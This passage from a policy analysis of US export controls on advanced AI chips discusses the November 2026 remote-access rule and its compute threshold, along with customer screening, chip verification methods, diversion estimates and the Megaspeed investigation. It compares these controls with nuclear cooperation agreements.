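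Privacy law can make these checks harder. EU data protection law accepts a legal duty as grounds for collecting personal data only if the duty comes from EU or national law. A Polish operator that copied customers' passports to satisfy BIS would need another justification, which a customer could contest. Ownership records are also harder to consult since the EU's highest court struck down general public access to national ownership registers in 2022. In March 2025, the US Treasury Department exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal register, so an operator in Malaysia may find the owners of a Delaware shell company as hard to identify as those of a Caribbean one.

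A host government can fix much of this by requiring the checks under its own law and letting operators search its registers, but it can do little about customers who object to being monitored. A drug company, for example, may not want its cloud provider to know that it has started training a large model, even if the provider sees only the load on the chips.

Checks cost less, relative to what the customer pays, when the customer is larger. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, a plausible rental price, a customer with 760 of them pays about $16.6 million a year. An investigation costing $25,000 would add 0.15 percent to that amount. A student who rents one eight-chip server for five hours pays $100, and no operator can afford to trace a chain of parent companies for a $100 sale.

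Checking small customers lightly is sensible, but it lets a dishonest customer avoid closer checks by, for example, splitting 800 chips among twenty shell companies with 40 each. The operator might notice that the companies all paid from the same bank, or that their supposedly unrelated servers were exchanging data. But it would have to look for these signs, and it has a financial incentive not to find them.

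Some critics worry more about the effect on American industry. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that bills to restrict remote access would probably hold back adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises companies to prepare to document individual transactions, which would be a considerable burden on a service that opens and closes thousands of rentals a day.

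### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, operators checked data-center ownership and users because their licenses required it or as a precaution. In 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover cloud access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new remote-access rule narrows that position but does not abandon it.

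BIS did this by regulating the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask.

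"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 equivalents. The operator must include access it provides indirectly, for example through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese customer is not automatically ruled out.

When a data center takes on a Chinese customer of this size after its chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content are normally exempt from US export rules, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

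Two sites count as one if they are "linked," meaning the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this rule, an operator could stay under the limit by counting parts of one network as separate sites.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the product or video to show next, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad. It also means the operator must distinguish recommenders from language models, which is difficult because modern recommenders use some of the same methods. An operator that cannot see inside a customer's program may have only the customer's word for which kind it is.

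Operators that were already providing significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that applies before the deadline can still miss it if BIS is slow. The stated consequence of missing it is "future export restrictions," and it's unclear whether that would also be a violation in itself. Operators who signed their contracts while the 2009 and 2014 opinions stood have a fair argument that it should not be. A separate 30-day grace period, with its own conditions, covers shipments already on their way.

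BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. That leaves only 29 days before the February deadline to change the threshold for the operators it affects first.

The rule also considers where chip designers are headquartered. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centers, and therefore controlled, unless someone shows otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. This matters to a host state that hopes to design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan.

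Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS would no longer need to find an export or transfer of the chip. The bill could also reach chips inside the United States, which the November rule, written for overseas data centers, seems to leave out. Under current rules, a Malaysian operator may have to turn away a Chinese customer that could then rent the same chips in Virginia, which gives a host government good reason to complain.

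### Ninety-four servers or ninety-five

An imaginary Polish operator owns 200 servers with eight H100s each. It imported them without a license, and none of its owners is Chinese. A Chinese-owned company asks to rent 94 of the servers:

94 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 11.88 million TPP

This is below the threshold, so the operator needs no license under the new rule, though the bans on military and other barred users still apply. Six months later the customer wants one more server:

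95 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 12.01 million TPP

In this case, the operator needs a license before it gives the customer access, even though the chips are already in the building and will stay there. With Nvidia B200s, which have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 each, the license requirement would start at 42 servers.

| Servers rented to the customer | TPP | License under the remote access control |
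|---|---|---|
| 94 at one site | 11.88 million | No |
| 95 at one site | 12.01 million | Yes |
| 95 at one site, for a commercial recommender | 12.01 million | No |
| 60 in Warsaw and 40 in Kraków, not linked | 7.58 million and 5.06 million | No |
| 60 in Warsaw and 40 in Kraków, linked | 12.64 million | Yes |

It is less certain whether two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 50 servers each should be counted together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity," which suggests a separate count for each customer, but Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for "companies." A careful operator would add the two companies' servers together until BIS clarifies this.

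The threshold is based on how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. This makes it easy to check, but a customer can still do a lot of computing below it over time. In a year, 752 H100s provide about 6.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million hours on a close relative of the H100 to train its V3 model, which drew wide attention when it was released in December 2024. A customer just below the threshold could repeat that training run twice in less than a year.

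At 40 percent of peak speed, 752 H100s would take nearly 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Framework used for the most advanced models. The customer could stay within the rule by renting 94 servers from each of ten unconnected operators, but chips in ten separate places are poorly suited to a single training run. They would work well for running a finished model for many users. BIS says it wants to limit both training and running models, but the rule does much more to limit training.

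### Licenses for five more countries

The rule's other main part is a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies regardless of who the customers are and covers transfers within those countries. BIS had previously enforced only the headquarters test there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

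Microsoft can expand in Johor without a license because of the exclusion for American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. A Malaysian company expanding there needs a license, and so does a German or Japanese company, even though Germany and Japan are close American allies.

This makes some sense because BIS can fine an American parent or cut off its supply much more easily than it can pursue a local company. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee careful customer checks, so the remote access control applies to American operators too. The exclusion mainly gives them a head start. If licenses take months, a customer in Singapore that needs chips by spring will rent from an American company. Over time the five countries could end up with large data centers on their territory run by American companies, which is the outcome BIS is steering the UAE toward.

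Singapore responded first. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore takes its reputation seriously and does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the ministries for digital development and for trade were studying the details, and that the government said it was in contact with American officials. Singapore disapproved of evasion but did not promise to enforce the American rule itself.

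Comparable official statements from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are hard to find. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) worried about damage to the region's reputation and its plans for AI, but also saw a chance for governments to tighten their oversight of data centers.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. BIS still put Malaysia on the list sixteen months later. The permits may have been too weak, and they could not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that stayed in Johor. But the summary BIS published with the rule describes no measure that would get a country removed from the list, so the Malaysian government has little guidance on what to try next.

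## Checking that promises are kept, and responding when they are not

A promise to guard chips or screen customers is worth little to a supplier that can't tell whether the operator is keeping it. BIS could find out in several ways, from questioning the operator to reading records of what its chips are doing. The more intrusive methods can reveal more, but American rules rarely require them.

### Reports and registers

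The simplest check is a report from the operator listing its chips and where they are. It reveals unintended losses and bad bookkeeping, and gives a later inspector a list to compare with the chips in the racks. It won't catch an operator who lies, but a false report to BIS is itself an offense and may be easier to prove than diversion.

Reporting in 2026 is patchy. The Framework's twice-yearly inventories never came into use. G42 and Humain must file reports under their unpublished license conditions, and exporters must report license-free shipments to American companies in the five newly restricted countries.

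A chip register is a list of serial numbers, owners and locations, kept by someone other than the operator and updated whenever a chip changes hands. If a chip registered in Malaysia turned up for repair in another country, the register would reveal the discrepancy. It would not reveal an unreported sale until someone looked for the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a location register in seven of them, but no government appears to run one. American customs filings are a partial substitute, but they cover only exports from the United States, so they miss a server shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Abu Dhabi.

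Private researchers have tried to build a rough register from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A supplier working from public information would not know who owns roughly a fifth of the chips, though these chips aren't necessarily missing or diverted.

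### Visits, and who makes them

In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as promised. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the 2018 export control law authorizes such checks overseas, though BIS still needs the host state's consent. A visit can reveal that hardware is missing or that the buyer has an office but no data center. It reveals much less about remote users, because a rack looks the same whoever is renting it.

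BIS uses these checks, but it has few people to make them. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65. The two counts may not cover quite the same jobs. Kessler also asked for 669 enforcement positions in all, up from 299, and said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

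These officials cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to drone parts. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, or roughly 1,200 for each official abroad. Money is only part of the problem, because GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, even as its funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. That growth may since have reversed. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter, citing a GAO report, that the Commerce Department as a whole has lost about 20 percent of its staff.

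### A sample of serial numbers

An inspector can't look at every chip on a large site. Reading 50,000 serial numbers at an assumed two minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks. A random sample is much quicker. If a share p of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for n chips drawn at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each chip in the sample has a chance of 1 − p of being there, and the inspector notices nothing only if all n of them are. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 chips, or 1 percent, have gone, and the inspector looks for 300:

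1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

That is ten hours' work for one person. Smaller losses are much harder to notice:

| Chips missing | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1 percent) | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 500 (1 percent) | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,500 (5 percent) | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the site. A sample of 300 would be just as likely to reveal a 1 percent loss at a site with 500,000 chips, though that loss would be 5,000 chips.

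The formula depends on some assumptions that may fail in practice. The register has to be complete, and it should come from the exporters' sales records, since an operator could leave missing chips off its own list. The inspector has to draw the sample after arriving and be free to go anywhere on the site. The serial numbers have to be genuine. The formula also treats each draw as independent, so it slightly understates the true chance of detecting missing chips, because inspectors don't look for the same chip twice.

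The inspector also has to sample individual chips at random, not whole servers. Opening 38 servers of eight chips each would cover 304 chips with far less walking. But if the missing chips left as whole servers, this counts as only 38 draws, and the chance of noticing a 1 percent loss falls from 95 percent to about 32 percent.

Even an honest operator will have some chips away for repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported about 220 failures of the chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would have around 670 failures in the same period, so an inspector who can't find a chip has to ask for the repair records before concluding anything. Sampling also gives only a rough estimate of the loss. If 3 chips in a sample of 300 are missing without explanation, the 50,000-chip site could plausibly be missing anywhere from 100 to 1,400.

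Even a small team could detect large physical losses if the host let it in and BIS had a register of chips to sample from. Without access, the supplier can verify little. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the conditions on H200 sales to China difficult to audit once the chips are there.

### Checks by the host and by the chip

Host governments can monitor their borders all year, which American officers can't. The UAE's control system covers imports, exports and goods in transit, according to the Federal Register notice of July 2026. Malaysia's permits for exporting AI chips serve a similar purpose. Such controls can stop hardware from leaving the country, but they don't detect sales within the country or remote use. How well they work also depends on the host's willingness to enforce them.

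A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

From Abu Dhabi, that rules out all of China. The method can't give an address or show who is using the chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be stolen, broken or switched off. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can report a chip's approximate location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory. The July and November 2026 rules don't appear to require them.

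Usage records are the most intrusive check and the only one on this list that deals directly with remote access. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) therefore rates such records as usable now, but notes that they don't cover a company running its own machines or a customer who spreads work across several providers.

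Software can help an operator tell what kind of work a customer is running. Ansari reports that classifiers based on signals such as power consumption have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests used cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. Only some operators share usage data with the US government. The best-known case is G42's controlled environment, but how much it lets American officials see isn't public.

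A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. Ansari describes a design that would spread 10,000 small security circuits across an H100, using less than 1 percent of its area. Each circuit would count down an allowance of computation that has to be renewed. No working prototype exists, and by the estimate Ansari cites, development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. H100s already count their own operations, but the owner can access those counters through the chip's firmware, so they are useful mainly when the owner is honest.

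### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers worked largely from press reports of smuggling and allowed for cases that reporters had missed. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the scale of smuggling.

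Drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year, close to the think tank's median. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the two figures cover different years and both depend on what sources were willing to say.

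Both figures count smuggled hardware, so they exclude chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, and uses over a network. There seems to be no comparable public estimate of remote access.

Court cases give a firmer minimum, though the charges are allegations. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Kessler singled out an indictment of three people over an alleged multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. At $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars represents about 33,000 chips, so the charges, if true, put the total well above the bottom of the think tank's range.

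### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case of 2026, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, hasn't produced any public charges. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on November 17, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

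In one version of the public allegations, Megaspeed diverted the chips themselves to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links to the outlet's own investigation, whose headline puts Nvidia chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. In the other version, which appears in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips.

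Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been a violation, but renting out their computing power may not have been, given BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud access. If Megaspeed only rented its chips to others, its guilt may depend on who really owned it and what it told its suppliers. An agent who inspected the chips could have found every one in place and still learned little about the customers.

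Accounts also differ on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the pause followed the lawyer's intervention, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says prosecutors asked for it. Both could be true. The joint statement complains of inaccurate reporting but doesn't mention a lawyer or a pause. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats have asked for records that might settle the question.

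Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3 that the company had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He had resigned in November, but Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Megaspeed remains under investigation, and the official's statement was not a finding about it. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but at the hearing he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

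Singapore did its part as the host state by cooperating, which gave American agents access. The only known penalty came from Nvidia, which put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for the records. Seventeen months later, neither department had announced a sanction.

### Data centers as targets

The 2026 war with Iran showed that a host can lose a data center without breaking any promise. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company on damage to the buildings and power supply, and further damage from the water used to fight fires. A second part of AWS's Bahrain region failed in April, taking the whole region offline.

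On September 15 AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones that make up its UAE region. Most customers had already moved. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) confirms both losses. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but AWS's account, as Markovic gives it, mentions only drones.

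AWS hasn't said how many AI chips it lost, if any. Its regions spread data over several sites so that one can fail without stopping the rest, but AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain was more than this design could withstand. A single large AI campus would be more exposed, because its chips have to sit close together to train a model.

A host government can sensibly promise to take reasonable precautions against attack, but not that no missile will get through. International law takes a similar approach. Many investment treaties require a state to give foreign investors "full protection and security," and in 1990 an arbitration tribunal ruled that this did not make Sri Lanka automatically liable for a shrimp farm destroyed during its civil war. Sri Lanka still had to pay because it had not taken reasonable precautions. For a data center, these might include air defense, warnings to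 the operator and stronger buildings. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The supplier's own conduct also affects the risk of attack. Iran struck Gulf data centers in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli campaign. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), an opinion piece from a publication critical of American military intervention, argues that Washington made the data centers targets by using them for military work as well. If so, a host has a fair claim to American help in defending them and could reasonably ask that the military work run elsewhere.

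A strike also makes chips harder to account for. The owner can't easily tell which ones burned and which were stolen, and a damaged building has fewer working locks and cameras. The host could promise to seal the site quickly and let the owner and American officials count what is left, which it should be able to do even if it can't stop missiles.

### Fines, cutoffs and kill switches

The largest recent fines have been against exporters. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In his July 2026 testimony, Kessler listed settlements and penalties of $252 million for the equipment maker Applied Materials, $95 million for the design software company Cadence and $36 million for Bosch. These cases concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, microelectronics and automotive software, and none involved an operator breaking its promises about running an AI data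 center. They show that BIS can collect from companies that do a lot of business in the United States, which a local operator in the Gulf may not.

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. That may not deter a dealer who expects to get away with it. If a dealer makes a profit of half the shipment's value by diverting it, a fine of twice the value removes the expected gain only if the dealer has at least a one in four chance of paying:

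0.5 ÷ 2 = 25 percent

Prison is a stronger deterrent for people within reach of American courts, since willful violations carry up to 20 years.

BIS can cut off a data center operator's future chips by suspending or revoking a license, removing the company from an approved list, or putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that generally can't receive American technology without a license. A company can lose its place on an approved list even without a breach. For example, the three Chinese facilities mentioned by Miller & Chevalier lost their older validated end user status at the end of 2025 as part of a wider tightening of policy. A cutoff takes time to have an effect because the operator keeps the chips it already has. The supplier can apply some more immediate pressure by withholding repairs, spare parts and software updates.

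A kill switch, which would let an authority turn chips off remotely, would work at once. About half of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied include one. No supplier is publicly known to have used one on an AI data center, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them. A hostile government or criminal who obtained the keys could shut down hospitals and banks along with the intended target. Buyers would also have a strong reason to look for chips without a kill switch. Switching off the electricity is simpler but requires someone on site or the host's cooperation.

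### Punishing a partner

A supplier may have good evidence of a breach and still decide not to act. The UAE supports American military operations, invests heavily in the United States and hosts data centers for several large American companies. Suspending chip exports to the whole country would hurt those companies as well as G42. The evidence may also come from spies or intercepted messages that the United States doesn't want to reveal. The host government may have had no part in a company's breach, and a public penalty could make it less willing to help with the next inspection.

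BIS has shown restraint even when no ally's interests were at stake. Its May 2026 guidance spared chips that genuine data center operators had already installed, and Crowell & Moring (2026) note that it also let the operators keep servicing them. That seems reasonable where operators relied on unclear rules, but it also shows how reluctant a regulator can be to shut down chips already in use.

Warren's letter makes the harsher charge that BIS had added nothing to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, after adding 465 entries in 2023. One of the letter's own questions contradicts this by referring to four additions in 2026. The letter also cites reports that BIS refused to list over 100 companies flagged as security risks, and objects that BIS let G42 receive chips without a license despite reported concerns about diversion to China. BIS takes the opposite view of the UAE's record, and neither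 side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide between them.

If a supplier's only penalty is very severe, a host can reasonably doubt that the supplier will use it. Smaller penalties are more credible. BIS could delay the next shipment, require a fresh count of the chips or bar one site from expanding, and lift the measure once the operator had fixed the problem. Expiry dates also help, because the supplier can end access by doing nothing. G42's approval, for example, will end in April 2027 unless BIS renews it. The Emirati government's own agencies have access with no end date, so withdrawing it would take a new rule and a public dispute with an ally.

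## Learning from agreements that trade access for safeguards

Governments have exchanged controlled goods for security promises since the 1950s, mostly in nuclear trade. Unlike the chip deals, many of these agreements are legally binding, with published texts, independent inspectors and stated penalties.

### Nuclear cooperation under section 123

The US Atomic Energy Act bars the export of reactors, major reactor parts and reactor fuel to any country without a cooperation agreement that meets section 123 of the Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) count more than 20 of these agreements in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress.

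A section 123 agreement is binding but does not guarantee sales, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still decides on each export. The United States signed one with China in 1985, but Congress held up the licenses and then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown, so trade could not begin until March 1998. A chip supplier could likewise sign a binding agreement and still approve each shipment separately.

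Section 123 sets nine conditions for countries without nuclear weapons. Most have a rough equivalent for chips:

| Section 123 condition | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on supplied items last forever | Monitoring for a chip's working life |
| International inspectors cover all of the country's nuclear material, whoever supplied it | Checks on every large data center in the host state |
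| No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose | Bans on particular users and uses |
| The United States can demand items back after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards | A right to take chips back |
| No transfer to others without US consent | No resale, or remote access for barred users, without consent |
| Adequate physical security | Site and network standards |
| US consent before enriching or reprocessing the material | Consent before training the most advanced models |
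| US approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Approval for storing the weights of those models |
| The same conditions on anything made with sensitive technology from the United States | Conditions on models trained with the chips |

The 19 guidelines for approved data centers already covered several of these, including physical security, training and the storage of model weights, but they did not cover the rest of the host country. American chip rules have also moved away from the last condition. American rights extend to the plutonium a reactor produces, but since BIS dropped its control on model weights, they mostly cover only a data center's chips and not the models it produces.

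Of the conditions the United States places on its nuclear supplies, the ban on any military use fits chips least well. The July 2026 rule lets the UAE's armed forces receive AI chips without a license.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, does most of the checking. Its inspectors work under an agreement with each country, so a host that admits them is not admitting officials from the state that sold it the reactor. No such body exists for chips, and the 25 enforcement officials BIS had abroad in July 2026 could not do the job alone.

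The penalties are partly automatic. If a partner tests a nuclear device, or materially violates its safeguards or its cooperation agreement, the president must end nuclear exports to it. The president can waive the cutoff by telling Congress that it would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security." The waiver takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within 60 days. An ally can therefore still escape punishment, but only if the president gives a written reason. A similar rule would be an improvement for chips, because BIS can now ignore a breach without saying anything.

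The right to demand items back would be easier to exercise for chips than for nuclear fuel, which is dangerously radioactive after use. An ordinary cargo plane can carry servers back if the host releases them. But the host can keep a copy of any model it has trained on them.

Governments can also adapt Section 123 agreements without a new treaty, through what the Act calls subsequent arrangements. The Energy Secretary publishes a finding that an arrangement isn't "inimical to the common defense and security," and the arrangement can take effect 15 days later. Some arrangements, such as those on reprocessing, go to Congress first. In 1988 Japan obtained 30 years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. India got permission to reprocess on condition that it built a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards, and a 2010 arrangement set out how American officials could inspect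 the security there. A chip agreement will need a similar way to update its terms, since any threshold in total processing performance (TPP) will be out of date within a few years.

A single agreement covers the European Union's 27 members through Euratom, its nuclear agency. The AI Diffusion Framework could have followed that precedent instead of splitting the members between two tiers.

### The UAE's promise and Saudi Arabia's better terms

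The UAE went further than section 123 requires. Under its 2009 agreement, the country "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory," which rules out enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. Both processes can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Act requires American consent only for material connected to American supplies, but the UAE gave up these activities regardless of who supplied the equipment. A Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009) hearing record describes the ban as "not merely a pledge" because it is part of the agreement, in Article 7.

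The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would export anything, which it did in December 2010. Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA can inspect only what a government has declared. The Protocol gives it access to undeclared sites and to workshops that hold no nuclear material. If the UAE ever enriches uranium, the United States can end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back.

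Few countries have accepted a binding commitment against enrichment in their nuclear cooperation agreements with the US. The agreements with the UAE and Taiwan both contain one, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a political commitment, in its preamble, to buy fuel on the international market. Chip negotiators could likewise put a host's binding commitments in the articles and its political commitments in the preamble.

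In return, the UAE got access to American nuclear technology, although it bought its reactors from South Korea. The Korean design and some of the parts came from the United States, so the project needed American permission, much as exporting an advanced AI chip made in Taiwan does today.

The UAE also protected itself against a neighbor getting a better deal. Under an agreed minute quoted in Congressional Research Service (2020), the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbor does get better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it doesn't receive those terms automatically.

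Saudi Arabia has now negotiated better terms. The agreement that the U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed on July 20 and 22, 2026, neither rules out enrichment nor requires the Additional Protocol (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). According to a detailed analysis by the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, the two governments will spend two years studying enrichment. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment to 5 percent, the level for ordinary reactor fuel, and after a further study to 20 percent. Press reports describe an American-run "black box" plant whose technology Saudi staff couldn't see. The association points out that Saudi Arabia could seize such a plant if relations broke down, a risk that also applies to an American-owned data center.

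A separate safeguards agreement lets the IAEA inspect "covered sites," where the two countries work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. It doesn't appear to guarantee access to undeclared sites elsewhere in the kingdom. In a November 30 brief urging senators to reject the deal, the Arms Control Association adds that inspectors would also be unable to visit uranium mines and centrifuge workshops without nuclear material. License conditions on chips have a similar gap because they apply only to the sites that receive American hardware. A host could still serve barred customers from a data center with Chinese chips.

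The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. President Trump sent it to Congress on August 24 for a review of 90 days in session. After that, it can take effect unless Congress passes a law against it. On October 15, two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block it (Krakoff (2026), in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). On December 1, they expected a vote within days and called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Even if both chambers passed the resolution, Trump could veto it.

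The Associated Press story *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (WGAU, 2026) gives December 14 as the deal's planned start date, but the two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes. Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, which the text does not require, and he could enforce that condition by withholding the American note. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect but warns that the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it hard to carry out.

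The deal's supporters say it has enough safeguards and would keep Russia and China from getting the business. The second point has some merit, since Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies are competing to build the first Saudi reactors. But neither Russia nor China has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, so Washington may not have needed to concede on enrichment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sent the president a joint memorandum on the deal, had cowritten a Senate bill that would have required the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment.

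The UAE has kept its promise for 17 years, but the standard weakened because the supplier offered a neighbor easier terms. A host that accepts strict conditions on chips would be wise to ask for a clause like the UAE's. The clause would also give the supplier a reason to refuse the next country's demands, since it might have to extend every concession to earlier partners.

The Saudi nuclear agreement is also far more open than the Saudi chip memorandum. Two side letters remain secret, but Congress and the public can read the main agreement and the safeguards text, and there was time to object before either took effect.

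### How many suppliers came to ask for the same conditions

One country's export conditions have limited effect if buyers can go elsewhere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, addresses this by binding sellers as well as buyers. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The same article bars every party from supplying them with nuclear material or specialized equipment unless safeguards apply. In exchange for accepting safeguards, Article IV promises these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology.

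The nuclear system's treaty obligation on suppliers to require safeguards is the part that would add most to current chip policy. A supplier that undercuts the others on safeguards breaks that obligation, so a buyer gains less by playing suppliers off against each other.

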